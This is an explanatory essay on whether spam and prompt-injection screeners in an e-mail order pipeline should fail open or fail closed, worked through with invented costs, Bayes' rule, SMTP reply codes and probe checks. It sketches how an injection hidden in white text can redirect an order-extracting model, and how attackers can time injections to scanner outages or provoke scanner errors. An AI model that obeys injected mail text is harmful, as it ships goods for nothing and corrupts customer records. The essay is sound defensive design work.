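# Fail-open or fail-closed: what spam classifiers and injection scanners should do when they cannot give a verdict

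## Screening gates and what happens when they give no verdict

A screening gate is the point in an e-mail pipeline where software passes, blocks or delays a message based on the verdict of a screener, a program that judges whether the message is harmful. Spam filters have long done this job on mail servers. Some companies now have language models read their incoming mail, so their pipelines often need a second screener that looks for text written to take control of the model. Either screener can fail to give a verdict because it crashes, times out or returns something the gate cannot use. When that happens, a fail-open gate passes the message, and a fail-closed gate blocks or delays it.

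### One order on its way to the database

An imaginary wholesaler of pump parts receives 10,000 messages a day in its orders inbox (all figures in this example are invented). A spam classifier removes the 4,000 that are spam. The remaining 6,000 go to an injection scanner, and 1 in 10,000 of those carries an injection. A language model then reads the mail and writes orders to the company's database, and the warehouse ships whatever the database lists.

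A customer e-mails an order for forty seals. Her company's mail server connects to the wholesaler's server and offers the message under the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), the commands and numbered replies that mail servers exchange. While the connection is open, the wholesaler's server runs the spam classifier, which scores how likely the message is to be unwanted bulk mail. The score is based on evidence such as the message's wording, its links and the past record of the sending address. The gate then compares the score with a threshold. The order's score is below the threshold, so the server accepts the message.

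An injection scanner checks e-mail for prompt injection, which is text written to make a language model follow it as an instruction. This can work because the model receives its operator's instructions and the e-mail as one run of text. For example, an attacker might use white letters on a white background to tell the model to enter the order at a price of zero. The scanner, which may itself be a small language model, returns a label or a probability. A spam classifier is a poor substitute because an injection can arrive in a well-written message from a real customer's hijacked account, with none of the signs of bulk mail.

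In the last step, extraction, the language model turns the e-mail into structured fields (customer number, part number, quantity, delivery address), and another program writes them to the database. No person reads the message. Romitelli (2026), in *I Stopped Letting Emails Poison My Extractor*, describes a mistake at this step in a recruiting pipeline. A job candidate's record contained the recruiter's phone number, which came from the recruiter's signature in a forwarded e-mail. No attacker was involved. Extraction had run, the database had accepted the record, and nothing on the screen looked wrong. This is one engineer's account, without counts, but the mechanism is general. Later automations act on the wrong record, and reviewers are slow to doubt it because it looks legitimate. An injected order for pump seals would also be a well-formed row among thousands of others.

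The base rate, the share of messages reaching a gate that are harmful, is 40% at the wholesaler's spam classifier and 0.01% at its injection scanner. The scanner should therefore receive about 0.6 injections a day, or about 219 a year. If mail arrives evenly around the clock and the scanner goes down for an hour, about 250 messages arrive, and the chance that they include an injection is roughly 2.5%. In an hour without the spam classifier, about 417 messages arrive, of which 167 are spam.

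These calculations assume that attackers do not time their attacks, but an attacker who can bring the scanner down, or can tell that it is down, will send the injection then. They also treat the gates as independent. If the spam gate fails open for long, the scanner's load rises from 6,000 messages a day to 10,000, which could make it time out as well.

### Wrong verdicts and missing verdicts

A working screener still makes mistakes. A false positive is a harmless message judged harmful, and a false negative is a harmful message judged harmless. A better screener or a different threshold can reduce either kind of error, but neither helps when the screener has crashed.

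There is also a difference in what the gate has to go on. At the moment it happens, a false negative looks exactly like a correct pass, so no rule can single it out. A missing verdict usually leaves some trace at once (a broken connection, an expired timer), and the designer can write a rule for it in advance. It comes in four kinds:

1. No answer. The scanner's process has crashed, and the gate's request to it fails.
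2. Late answer. The gate waits five seconds, and the scanner needs nine to get through a long thread.
3. Unusable answer. A reply arrives in time but contains no judgement, such as an empty result or a score of 7 on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Message only partly inspected. The scanner reads the first few pages of a long e-mail and returns "clean", and the injection is on the last page.

Commercial services show all of these, and their status codes can mislead. According to the October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the documentation for the filters around the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, a prompt that the filter classified as harmful returned HTTP code 400, which normally means an error, even though the filter had reached a verdict. If the filter was down or could not finish in time, the request completed unfiltered with code 200, which normally means success. The only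 sign was an error object in the response with the message "The contents are not filtered". A customer could easily miss this fail-open default, which the documentation describes for text that the model returns.

A screening gate can return an unusable answer. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, users reported a filter error, and one posted a response whose object for filter results was empty. These reports do not establish the cause. A program that searches an empty object for a warning will find none, just as it would for a harmless message.

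Partial inspection is the hardest of the four to notice, because the scanner still returns a well-formed answer on time. The text may be too long, or it may reach the scanner in a form the scanner doesn't examine. Microsoft offered a check for "indirect attacks", its term for injections in documents and e-mails, but the check covered only text that the developer had marked as a document. An e-mail pasted into the prompt without those marks could pass through a working filter without being checked for injections. The same documentation advised developers to escape line breaks and accented letters in the e-mail so that the filter could parse it. Romitelli's pipeline checks length at the start and raises an error if an e-mail body exceeds 120,000 characters, rather than cutting the text. The error is a nuisance, but it replaces a possible partial inspection with a failure that someone can see.

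### Three ways of not passing a message

Security writers often treat failing open as a defect in itself. *CWE-636*, an entry in the catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, defines it as a design that responds to a failure by falling back to a less secure state than other available options. The entry attributes this design mostly to a wish to "fail functional", that is, to keep the product working and save on administration and support. That is a fair warning about motives, but the definition ranks the options by security alone, and a wholesaler also has to consider how the more secure option affects its orders. The terms fail-open and fail-closed are more useful as descriptions of what happens to the message. Usage varies, however. *One Word Opens the Gate* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, October 2026), a paper on guardrail models, which decide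 whether an AI agent may take an action, calls any wrong "allow" a fail-open error, even when the model has given a verdict.

Fail-closed covers three different actions, and a good deal of the argument about it goes wrong because people picture only the harshest.

| Action | Reply to the sending server | Where the message is | What an honest customer suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 5xx, permanent failure | Back with the sender, usually with a failure notice | She has to read the notice and order some other way |
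| Defer | 4xx, temporary failure | In the sending server's queue | A delay, unless the outage outlasts the retries |
| Hold | 2xx, accepted | In the wholesaler's own storage | A delay, or a lost order if nobody releases it |

IANA's *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP) Enhanced Status Codes Registry* defines the reply codes. A code beginning with 4 means that the message is valid but a temporary condition is holding it up, and that sending it later may succeed. A code beginning with 5 means that resending the message unchanged is unlikely to help. Egressif's *SMTP Errors* quotes a rule of thumb from RFC 5321, the SMTP standard, that a failure is temporary if the same command could succeed later with no change in its form or in the properties of sender or receiver. A crashed classifier fits that description well, because the customer's order has nothing wrong with it and the same message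 will go through once the classifier is back.

Deferring relies on the sending server, which the wholesaler does not run. Under the standard, that server "SHOULD try again", which falls short of an obligation. Egressif notes the standard's caveat that two sites may not agree on what counts as transient.

Timing also limits the choice, because the wholesaler's server can reject or defer a message only while the sending server is waiting for its reply. Once the server accepts the message, the wholesaler is responsible for delivering it, and the usual remaining way to fail closed is to hold it. The injection scanner in the pipeline above runs after acceptance, so if its gate fails closed, the wholesaler needs somewhere to store held mail and a person or program to clear it.

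If the gate holds the 250 messages from the scanner's one-hour outage until the scanner returns, the customers get their seals a little later, and most won't notice. If the scanner had run earlier, during the SMTP connection, and the gate had rejected the messages, a large share of those customers would have received failure notices for valid orders. The risk of losing 250 orders is therefore an objection to rejecting messages, which is only one way to fail closed.

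### The principle of fail-safe defaults

The usual authority cited for failing closed is Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", reads: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." A system that follows this principle denies access by default and identifies the conditions under which it permits access. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

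For a mail gate, this means passing a message only when the scanner has returned "clean", rather than whenever it has not returned "harmful". The two rules give the same results as long as the scanner gives a verdict on every message. When it returns nothing, the permission rule blocks the message and the exclusion rule passes it. A designer who writes the exclusion rule has therefore chosen fail-open, perhaps without noticing that there was a choice.

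Saltzer and Schroeder's reason was that some mistakes are easier to notice than others. A mistake in a mechanism that explicitly grants permission tends to refuse access, which people who need it soon notice, whereas a mistake in one that explicitly excludes people tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. They were writing about design and implementation mistakes, so applying the argument to outages extends it. Another of their eight principles, "complete mediation", applies to outages more directly. It requires a check on every access, explicitly including during initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when a screener is likely to return no verdict.

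The reason applies fairly well to the injection scanner, because nothing draws attention to a false order in the database. But it assumes that somebody notices the refusal. A customer whose order bounces may telephone. If her order sits in a hold queue that nobody watches, she gets no failure notice and the wholesaler gets no complaint, at least until the seals fail to arrive. With a spam filter in front of an inbox that people read, a wrongly delivered message can be easier to notice than a wrongly held one, because the reader sees the spam at once but may never learn of the good message in quarantine. Saltzer and Schroeder thought their principles most useful as warnings rather than as absolute rules, so that a violation calls for a careful review of the design.

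Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, goes further and disputes a premise of the 1975 argument. On his reading, the argument assumes that the purpose of a system is to use information. If the system refuses Alice's request, she still has the information she had before, so refusal does no harm. That no longer follows where software controls physical things. In one of his cases, an attack flooded the internet connection of a heating system in the Finnish town of Lappeenranta. The heaters rebooted to restore contact, but the connection was still down, so they kept rebooting until the heating shut off.

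An orders inbox falls between Massacci's two cases. Refusing a message leaves the database unchanged, which is the safe state Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind, but it can harm a customer whose pump is leaking and who needs the seals tomorrow. Whether refusal is safe therefore depends on how long it lasts and how its harm compares with that of a bad order. Official guidance can lack detail on this point. Massacci cites a US Department of Homeland Security catalogue of security measures that requires an organization to select "an appropriate failure mode", such as fail-open or fail-closed, but gives no method for selecting one.

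## Pricing the two wrong guesses

When a screener gives no verdict, any default is a guess that may let through a harmful message or block a harmless one. A designer who can roughly estimate the damage from each mistake and the share of messages that are harmful can compare the defaults by their average damage per message.

### The break-even probability

Call the chance that a message is harmful p, the cost of passing a harmful message H, and the cost of blocking a harmless one B. Correct guesses cost nothing. Passing then costs p·H on average and blocking costs (1 − p)·B, so passing is cheaper when

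p·H < (1 − p)·B

Collecting the terms in p gives p·(B + H) < B. Passing is therefore cheaper as long as p is below

B / (B + H)

which is the break-even probability. If the two mistakes cost the same, it is 0.5. If blocking a harmless message costs nine times as much as passing a harmful one, it is 0.9, and the gate should pass even a message that is 80% likely to be harmful.

A working screener estimates p, the probability that a message is spam or an injection, from the message itself. If it returns no verdict, the designer usually has to use the base rate of such messages at that point in the system, though an error caused by the message is a reason to set p higher. In an ordinary outage, every message has the same p and gets the same treatment.

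The standard source for this reasoning is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which says to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost, even if another answer is more likely to be true. For example, a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. The costs don't have to be money, and Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness.

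Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. His example is a well-known German loan dataset that came with a table of costs, with 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for the two correct decisions. Elkan objects that refusing an applicant leaves the bank's cash unchanged whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the cost of refusal should be the same in both cases. The table instead counts a missed profit as a cost of 1 alongside an actual loss of 5.

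The rule above has the same form, since blocking costs B for a harmless message and nothing for a harmful one. This doesn't distort the choice, which depends only on the difference in cost between passing and blocking the same kind of message. Elkan's formula for the threshold uses only those differences. But if someone counts a $20 order as both a $20 loss when the gate blocks it and a $20 gain when the gate passes it, B becomes $40, twice what it should be.

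### What happens to a blocked message

B depends heavily on what the gate does with the messages it blocks. *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, a 2000 study by Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, shows how much. They tested a classifier that estimates the probability of spam from the words in a message. They used λ for the number of missed spam messages that would be as bad as one blocked real message, which is B/H in the notation above. Their filter blocked a message when its probability of being spam was above λ/(1 + λ), which equals the break-even probability, B/(B + H).

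| What the filter does with a blocked message | Weight λ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes it | 999 | 0.999 |
| Returns it and asks the sender to re-send it to a private address, counting the sender's extra work | 9 | 0.9 |
| Returns it in the same way, ignoring the sender's extra work | 1 | 0.5 |

These weights are judgements rather than measurements. The 999 comes from an earlier spam study, and the argument for it is that most users would find losing a real message unacceptable. The weight of 9 is for a gentler procedure, described more fully in the same group's *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* (2000). The sender gets an apology and a riddle, such as naming the capital of France, so that a spammer's software can't forward the message to the private address automatically. Recovering a real message this way takes somewhat more work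 than deleting a spam message by hand. A follow-up paper, *Stacking classifiers for anti-spam filtering of e-mail*, kept the same three weights but used 1 for a filter that only flags a message as possible spam.

The experiment also compared each version of the filter with a baseline that let every message through, as a fail-open spam gate does during an outage. The test collection held 2,893 messages, of which 481 were spam. When blocking a real message counted 1 or 9 times as much as missing a spam message, the filter was consistently better than the baseline. With a weight of 999, the plainest version caught about 74% of the spam, and its reported precision implies that it blocked only about two real messages. Its weighted error was still more than four times the baseline's, because at that weight a single blocked real message outweighs all 481 spam messages. The paper concluded that the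 filter wasn't viable at that weight if it deleted what it blocked.

A gate that fails closed blocks every real message, not just two. On the same collection, if blocking a real message counts 999 times as much as passing a spam message, deleting everything would produce about 5,000 times the weighted error of passing everything. Even with equal weights, it would produce five times the error, because real messages outnumbered spam five to one.

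### Deferral as a third action

The gate may also have a third option, which is to wait. Pattern recognition researchers have long studied classifiers that can decline to answer. They call this the "reject option", a confusing name here because nothing is sent back to the sender. The classic paper, Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gives a rule for when to decline.

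*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states the rule for the case where either kind of error costs 1 and declining costs c, with c below 0.5. The classifier should decline whenever the probability of its best answer is 1 − c or less. If c is 0.2, a mail gate following this rule would pass a message whose chance of harm is below 0.2, block one whose chance is above 0.8, and decline to decide in between. The paper proves that this is equivalent to making two decisions of Elkan's kind, one with a threshold of c and the other with 1 − c.

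The two mistakes at a mail gate rarely do equal harm, so the designer needs a more general rule. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives one, which is to decline when the expected loss from deciding is at least the loss from declining. The loss from declining depends on what happens next. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) mentions passing the case to a human expert. It also separates ambiguous cases from cases unlike anything in the training data, but in both the software has examined the case. In an outage nothing has examined the message, but the designer can still compare the losses by using the base rate in place of the classifier's estimate.

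Suppose deferring a harmless message costs D, the price of the delay. Deferring a harmful one costs the company nothing, provided the screener is back and catches it when it returns. The average costs per message are then:

- pass: p·H
- defer: (1 − p)·D
- reject: (1 − p)·B

As long as a delay does less harm than a lost message, deferring is better than rejecting, whatever p is. Elkan points out that an option is never worth choosing if it does at least as much harm as another in every case, which rules out rejection here. That leaves passing and deferring, and the break-even probability between them is D/(D + H).

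D has to include the expected cost of failed deferrals. If one deferred order in 200 never arrives, and a lost order costs $20, that adds $0.10 to the cost of deferring each harmless message. Human review needs a slightly different calculation because a reviewer spends the same time on harmful and harmless messages. If a review costs R, passing the message is cheaper when p·H is less than R.

### The costs at the spam gate

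At the wholesaler's spam gate 40% of messages are spam. Say that a delivered spam message costs the company $0.05, a lost order $20 and an hour's delay to an honest message $0.10 (all invented, like the rest of the example). If every harmless message is an order and a rejected order is a lost one, then for each message without a verdict:

- passing costs 0.4 × $0.05 = $0.02
- deferring costs 0.6 × $0.10 = $0.06
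- rejecting costs 0.6 × $20 = $12

Over a one-hour outage, with about 417 messages, that comes to roughly $8, $25 and $5,000. Rejecting is by far the most expensive option, and this doesn't depend on the exact cost of a rejected order. If nine customers in ten read the failure notice and order again, so that the average rejected order costs only $2, rejecting still costs $1.20 per message, 60 times as much as passing.

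The case for passing rather than deferring is much weaker. Deferring becomes cheaper once a delivered spam message costs more than $0.15, because 0.4 × $0.15 is $0.06. For an employee who costs the company $30 an hour, $0.15 is 18 seconds of work. If spam reaches extraction and creates junk orders, finding and deleting them probably takes longer than that.

In the 2000 study's terms, the wholesaler's weight is 400 if the gate rejects and 2 if it defers. These weights give thresholds of 99.75% and about 67%, both above the base rate of 40%.

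Nicolai's *Multi-Probe Bayesian Spam Gating* describes a pipeline with a similar tradeoff. It looks for sales leads in about 1,000 e-mails a day, roughly 40% of them spam. By his figures, a missed spam message wastes about 350 milliseconds of computing, or about 140 seconds over a whole day without the gate, while a blocked lead might lose a deal worth thousands. If the file holding the classifier's weights is missing, the classifier passes everything, which Nicolai calls the safe default because it produces no false positives. He is right given his figures, but the lack of false positives is a good reason to fail open only when a false negative does little harm. His estimate of that harm includes only wasted computing.

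### The costs at the injection gate

One in 10,000 messages reaching the wholesaler's injection scanner carries an injection. Say that an injection that gets through costs $5,000, in goods shipped for nothing and in the work of untangling the records. Failing closed at this gate means holding the message. A person can then review it, at $2 a message, or the software can hold it until the scanner is back and scan it again, which costs the same $0.10 as any other hour's delay. For each message without a verdict:

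- passing costs 0.0001 × $5,000 = $0.50
- human review costs about $2
- an automatic retry costs about $0.10

In this example, an injection costs 100,000 times as much as a delivered spam message, but having a person check the held mail still costs four times as much as letting it all through. This is because reviewers would read 9,999 harmless messages for every injection, at a total cost of about $20,000. Review is cheaper than passing only if an injection costs more than about $20,000. That threshold falls to about $1,000 for an automatic retry and rises to about $200,000 if the wholesaler throws the held messages away at $20 an order.

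On these figures, a company would do better to fail open if its only way of clearing held mail is to have someone read it, and to fail closed if it can rescan automatically. The possibility that an injection could cost $5,000 therefore doesn't by itself justify failing closed. Blocking can also do harm at a security gate. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) points out that false positives interrupt legitimate work, add operating costs and reduce people's trust in the safeguard.

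Failing closed can be cheaper even when each error does much less harm. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) works through the costs of a monitor that checks a language model's answers. In its example, a missed error costs $50, having a senior agent review a correct draft costs $0.42, and the error rate is 2%. Without the monitor, errors cost an average of $1 per query. Reviewing every draft would cost about $0.42 per query, assuming the reviewers catch the errors. If that monitor went down, failing closed to human review would therefore be cheaper, even though each error does one hundredth of the harm of the wholesaler's injection, because errors are 200 times as common.

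### When nobody knows the base rate

All of these calculations need a value for p. Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says they are impossible to know exactly in practice. Elkan made a related point in 2001, announcing work with Zadrozny on problems where both the costs and the probabilities must be estimated.

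A company can at least count the spam it receives, but spam's share of mail varies widely. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* reports that it ran from 16.6% to 88.2% across research collections. In one user's mail, the daily share ranged from 32% to 90% within a month. "No fixed prior will be correct," Fawcett writes, where a prior is the probability of spam assumed before anyone looks at the message.

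With the wholesaler's prices, that range is wide enough to change the default. On a day with 32% spam, passing costs $0.016 per message and deferring costs $0.068. On a day with 90% spam, passing costs $0.045 and deferring costs $0.01. Deferring becomes cheaper when spam exceeds two thirds of messages. Fawcett suggests tracking the spam share with an average that gives more weight to recent days, and a gate could use that average to choose between passing and deferring. Rejecting costs far more than either, at $2 per message even on the 90% day.

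The base rate of injections is harder to estimate. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, treats one injection per 1,000 messages as realistic, which is ten times the wholesaler's rate. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) says only that a deployment which screens everything sees harmless text far more often than injected text. The test sets don't help estimate the rate. One that the latter paper uses, made up of e-mails, tables and code, has 2,435 injected examples and 1,200 harmless ones, because it was built to test detectors rather than to reflect real traffic.

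Counting the scanner's alarms doesn't solve the problem either. *PIDS-Bench* calculates the precision of several detectors, which is the share of their alarms that are correct. One detector's precision falls from 0.893 to 0.070 when the share of messages that are injections falls from one in 10 to one in 1,000. At the lower rate, about 13 in 14 alarms are false, so a designer who counted every alarm as an injection could easily set p more than ten times too high.

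An error of that size matters for some choices and not for others:

| Injections at the gate | Pass | Automatic retry | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.05 | $0.10 | $2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.50 | $0.10 | $2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5 | $0.10 | $2 |

If the wholesaler can rescan automatically, it only has to decide whether the attack rate is above or below 1 in 50,000, where passing and retrying cost the same. That is much easier than estimating the rate itself. If it has to choose between passing and human review, the break-even rate is 1 in 2,500. This is only four times the assumed base rate, so attacks timed to coincide with outages could push the rate past it.

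Some gates will have more evidence, such as a score from a simpler backup scanner, but the designer shouldn't read that score directly as p. Elkan proves a formula for converting a probability that is correct at one base rate into the correct probability at another, assuming that only the proportions of harmful and harmless messages have changed. If a backup scanner was trained on a collection in which half the messages were injections, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a message from that collection is an injection. At the wholesaler, where harmless messages outnumber injections 9,999 to 1, the same score means a chance of about 9 in 10,000, which is still high enough to make human review cheaper than passing the message.

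### Rare, very large losses

The $5,000 for an injection is an average, which can be hard to learn from experience. Suppose 99 injections in 100 cost $500 each to clean up and the hundredth costs $450,500, which still averages $5,000. If the wholesaler has dealt with 20 injections, there is an 82% chance that none of them was the expensive kind, in which case the average in its records will be $500. With that figure, passing costs $0.05 a message, half as much as an automatic retry, so the company will choose to fail open, even though it should fail closed given the true average.

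Even with a correct average, the rule treats one loss of $450,500 as no worse than 901 losses of $500. A small company might absorb the 901 losses over many years but go bankrupt from the single one. Such a company could reasonably pay more than the expected cost to avoid the large loss, which is the usual reason for buying insurance. The designer can represent this by entering a higher price for the worst cases, which Elkan's framework allows. But the extra amount is a judgement about how much risk the company can bear, and two sensible people could disagree about it by a factor of ten.

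A more reliable approach is to limit the loss itself. Sykes (2026), in *Prompt injection arrives by email*, advises companies to let software read, extract and draft automatically but to send anything financial to a human, so that a successful attack is "annoying rather than expensive". He runs a company that sells this kind of workflow software and gives no loss figures, but his advice is consistent with the calculation. If the warehouse requires a person to approve every order above, say, $1,000, whether or not the scanner is working, H becomes smaller and easier to estimate.

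A designer could instead vary H from message to message, as Elkan does for card payments, where approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment. This works less well for e-mailed orders because the gate acts before extraction, when the software doesn't yet know how large the order is, and an injection can change the amount anyway.

### Whose costs count

Androutsopoulos and colleagues use weights of 9 and 1 for the same procedure, in which the filter returns the message and the sender has to send it again. They say that 1 can be acceptable if the recipient doesn't care about the sender's extra work. Ignoring that work lowers the threshold for blocking a message from 0.9 to 0.5, even though the filter, the mail and the amount of work stay the same.

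The wholesaler's prices also depend on whose losses are counted. The $0.10 for an hour's delay covers only the wholesaler's own loss. Most customers would lose nothing in that hour, but one with a leaking pump might lose hundreds of dollars. If the average loss to customers is more than $0.40, the full cost of a delay is more than $0.50, and at the injection gate passing becomes cheaper than an automatic retry. An injection can also hurt customers, for instance by sending one customer's goods to a different address. Counting those losses raises H and makes failing closed look better again. The two prices are comparable only if both include customers' losses or both leave them out.

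Fawcett argues that only the end user knows how much harm a filtering mistake does, so users should be able to set how heavily each kind of mistake counts. That is sensible for a personal inbox, where the same person sees the spam and loses the legitimate mail. In the wholesaler's pipeline, the person who configures the gate, the clerk who clears up bad orders and the customer waiting for seals are three different people, and the customer has no access to the settings.

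A wrong guess can also cause losses beyond the message itself. Fawcett cites Ken Schneider, chief technology officer of the mail-filtering company BrightMail, who argued that blocking even a small amount of real mail defeats the purpose of a filter, because users then start checking the spam folder for missed messages. Similarly, a customer whose order disappears once may phone to confirm every later order, and a price of $20 for one lost order doesn't include the time the wholesaler's staff would spend answering those calls.

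## Telling an outage from an error the message caused

The expected-cost rule uses the probability that the unscanned message is harmful. When the screener fails for reasons unrelated to the message, that probability is the base rate. But some messages cause the failure. A very long thread can push the injection scanner past its time limit, and a damaged attachment can crash the code that opens it. If injections cause failures more often than ordinary orders do, a failure is evidence that the message is an injection.

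Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on keeping services running under stress, uses the term "Query of Death" for a request whose contents make the process handling it fail. Bray (2019), in *On Sharding*, calls such requests "poison pills" and says they are not rare. High Scalability's *Strategy*, which summarizes a lecture by Google's Jeff Dean, adds that nobody can get rid of them completely, because new queries and new software keep arriving. None of the three gives counts, and most such requests are probably harmless ones that happen to hit a bug.

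### The chance of an attack, given an error

Write A for "the message is an injection" and E for "the scanner returns an error". Bayes' rule gives the chance of an attack once the error has happened:

P(A | E) = P(E | A)·P(A) / [P(E | A)·P(A) + P(E | not A)·P(not A)]

The numerator is the share of all messages that are injections and cause an error. The denominator is the share of all messages, harmful or not, that end in an error. The rule is simpler in odds, where the odds of an attack after the error are the odds before it multiplied by P(E | A) / P(E | not A). The change in the odds therefore depends only on how much likelier an error is with an injection than with a harmless message.

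Suppose the wholesaler's scanner has lost power. Every message now produces an error, so both error probabilities are 1, their ratio is 1, and the chance of an attack stays at 1 in 10,000. Passing a message still costs $0.50, human review $2, and an automatic retry $0.10.

Now suppose the scanner is running, but half of all injections cause an error, as do 1 in 1,000 harmless messages (both figures invented). Then

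P(A | E) = (0.5 × 0.0001) / (0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.048

or about 4.8%. In daily terms, the 6,000 messages produce about 6.3 errors, of which 0.3 come from injections. Passing a message after such an error costs about $238 on average. Reviewing it costs about $1.90 if only the time spent on harmless messages counts, and $2 if all of it does.

The choice doesn't depend much on the guess that half of injections cause errors. Human review is better than passing the message once the chance of an attack exceeds four times the base rate, so an error has to be only about four times as likely with an injection as with a harmless message. At the spam gate, deferring is better than passing if an error is more than three times as likely with spam as with legitimate mail, and rejecting is better than passing if it is more than about 600 times as likely.

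The wholesaler can estimate the error rate for harmless messages from its logs, using hours when the scanner was otherwise working. The rate for injections is harder to estimate because it depends on the gate's default. Attackers have a reason to cause errors if the gate passes messages the scanner can't handle, but little reason if it holds them. If every injection caused an error, the chance that a message was an attack, given an error, would rise to about 9%. A low error rate for injections in last year's logs is therefore weak evidence for failing open next year.

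### A retry and a probe

A single error can look the same in both cases, so the gate needs a way to tell them apart. A short test does most of the work:

1. Scan the message again after a brief pause. If the scanner returns a verdict, use it.
2. If the scan fails again, send a probe, which is an ordinary e-mail that the scanner is known to label "clean". If the probe fails too, treat the failure as an outage.
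3. If the probe succeeds, scan the message one last time, in case the scanner recovered just before the probe. If the message still fails, treat the failure as specific to the message and hold it.

The retry filters out errors from brief faults, so an error that recurs is stronger evidence of an attack. Suppose nine in ten errors on harmless messages disappear on a second attempt, while errors caused by injections always recur. The chance of an attack is then about one in three after a second error, up from 4.8% after the first.

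More retries can do harm. Google advises limiting retries per request and perhaps setting a budget for the whole server, such as 60 a minute. It also warns against retrying at several layers at once. If three layers of software each make four attempts, one user action can produce 64 attempts at the bottom layer. Retrying a message that crashes the scanner is worse, since each attempt may take down another worker (a copy of the scanner that handles one message at a time). Google's search engine reduced a similar risk by sending a request to one machine before the others, which High Scalability calls a canary request. A mail gate can likewise make its last attempt on a worker that no other mail depends on.

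Mail servers already use probes for blocklists, the shared lists of addresses that send spam. *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010) requires every IPv4 blocklist to include the test address 127.0.0.2 and leave out 127.0.0.1. Servers that use the list should check both addresses from time to time. Levine explains that some operators shut a list down by deleting every entry, while others do it by listing the whole internet. A server that checked only one test address would miss one of these failures. The mail server mox, whose code is published on xmox.nl, makes both queries in its health check.

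The wholesaler should copy this and keep a harmful probe as well as a harmless one. A scanner that labels everything "clean" would pass the harmless probe, so only a message it should catch would expose the fault.

A probe can also mislead. An overloaded scanner may finish a three-line probe in time but still time out on every long e-mail, and the gate would then wrongly treat dozens of messages as the cause of their own errors. When the error is a timeout, the probe should be about as long as the message that failed. It should also go to the worker that handled that message, or at least to the same group of workers, because other workers may be running normally when that one is broken.

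### Sorting errors by the sender's influence

Some errors need no probe because their cause is obvious. The designer can sort the rest in advance by how much the sender could have contributed to them.

| Error | Sender's influence | An innocent cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message over the size limit | Complete | A long thread with old replies attached | Hold |
| Unreadable attachment | Complete | A password-protected order form | Hold |
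| Crash in the parser, the code that takes files apart | Large | An odd file from old software | Probe |
| Unparseable reply from the scanner | Large if the scanner is a language model | A new version with a different reply format | Probe |
| Timeout | Partial | Heavy load | Probe of similar length |
| Refused connection | Small, unless an earlier message crashed the scanner | A restart or network fault | Treat as an outage |

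An unparseable reply ranks high among the signs that the message caused the error, because a language model reads the message before replying and the sender's text can affect the form of the reply. A conventional classifier returns a number, so if its output can't be parsed, a software change is more likely to be the cause.

A sender can have complete influence over an error without bad intent. Many customers put passwords on files, and someone at the wholesaler will have to look at those orders. Existing mail products accept that extra work. Broadcom's *Configuring rules to address unscannable and encrypted files* describes a filter for Microsoft's Exchange mail server with default rules for both kinds of file. By default, the filter quarantines the entire message if a file exceeds a scanning limit.

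Timeouts are the hardest to classify because load and content both contribute. In a June 2026 test, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a web-shopping agent whose guardrail had a 30-second timeout. They reported in *From Shield to Target* that allowing actions after a timeout let a purchase through unreviewed, while blocking them cut completed tasks from 5 to 3 out of 10. An e-mailed order can usually wait an hour, so a mail gate can block it without abandoning the task.

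The malware filter in Exchange servers that companies run themselves handles errors differently depending on their kind, according to Microsoft's *Set-MalwareFilteringServer* documentation. By default, the server blocks a message that the filter can't scan. It defers the message up to three times, retrying about 5, 15 and 30 minutes after the original failure. If the last retry ends in a scan timeout or an engine error, the server immediately returns the message to its sender. For any other error, it keeps retrying for up to 48 hours, waiting an hour longer each time.

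Microsoft gives no reason for the difference, but the rule makes sense if a message that has timed out four times will probably always time out. Its weakness is that it considers only the type of error. Suppose the scanning engine is down for an hour and the server records engine errors. Messages from the first half hour would use up their retries before the engine came back. At the wholesaler's rate, about 125 messages that hadn't caused the error would be returned to customers. A probe before the final step would show that the engine was down for all messages.

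Error labels can be wrong, too. In a December post to the mailing list clamav-users (2025), a user of the open-source virus scanner ClamAV thought a scan had hit its two-minute time limit, but ClamAV had reported that the scan exceeded a size limit. The scan summary showed 96 seconds, so it isn't certain which limit caused the error. A gate can avoid some of this confusion by measuring the size and the elapsed time itself.

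### The objection that most errors are ordinary outages

An operator could fairly object that this sorting is for rare cases. Servers tend to fail together. *Minimizing correlated failures in distributed systems*, an article from Amazon Web Services, lists shared causes such as a fault in the network's address system, one operator's command sent to every machine, and identical software with identical limits. At the wholesaler, a one-hour outage causes 250 errors, about as many as messages themselves cause in 40 days. Someone who reads the error log will mostly see errors from outages, and may conclude that an error is almost no evidence about the message.

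That is true of the average error, but the gate doesn't have to treat errors alike. On a day with a one-hour outage, the wholesaler has about 256 errors, of which 6 are specific to a message. On the invented prices, its options for that day are:

- pass all 256, at an expected cost of about $1,560
- have a person review all 256, for about $512
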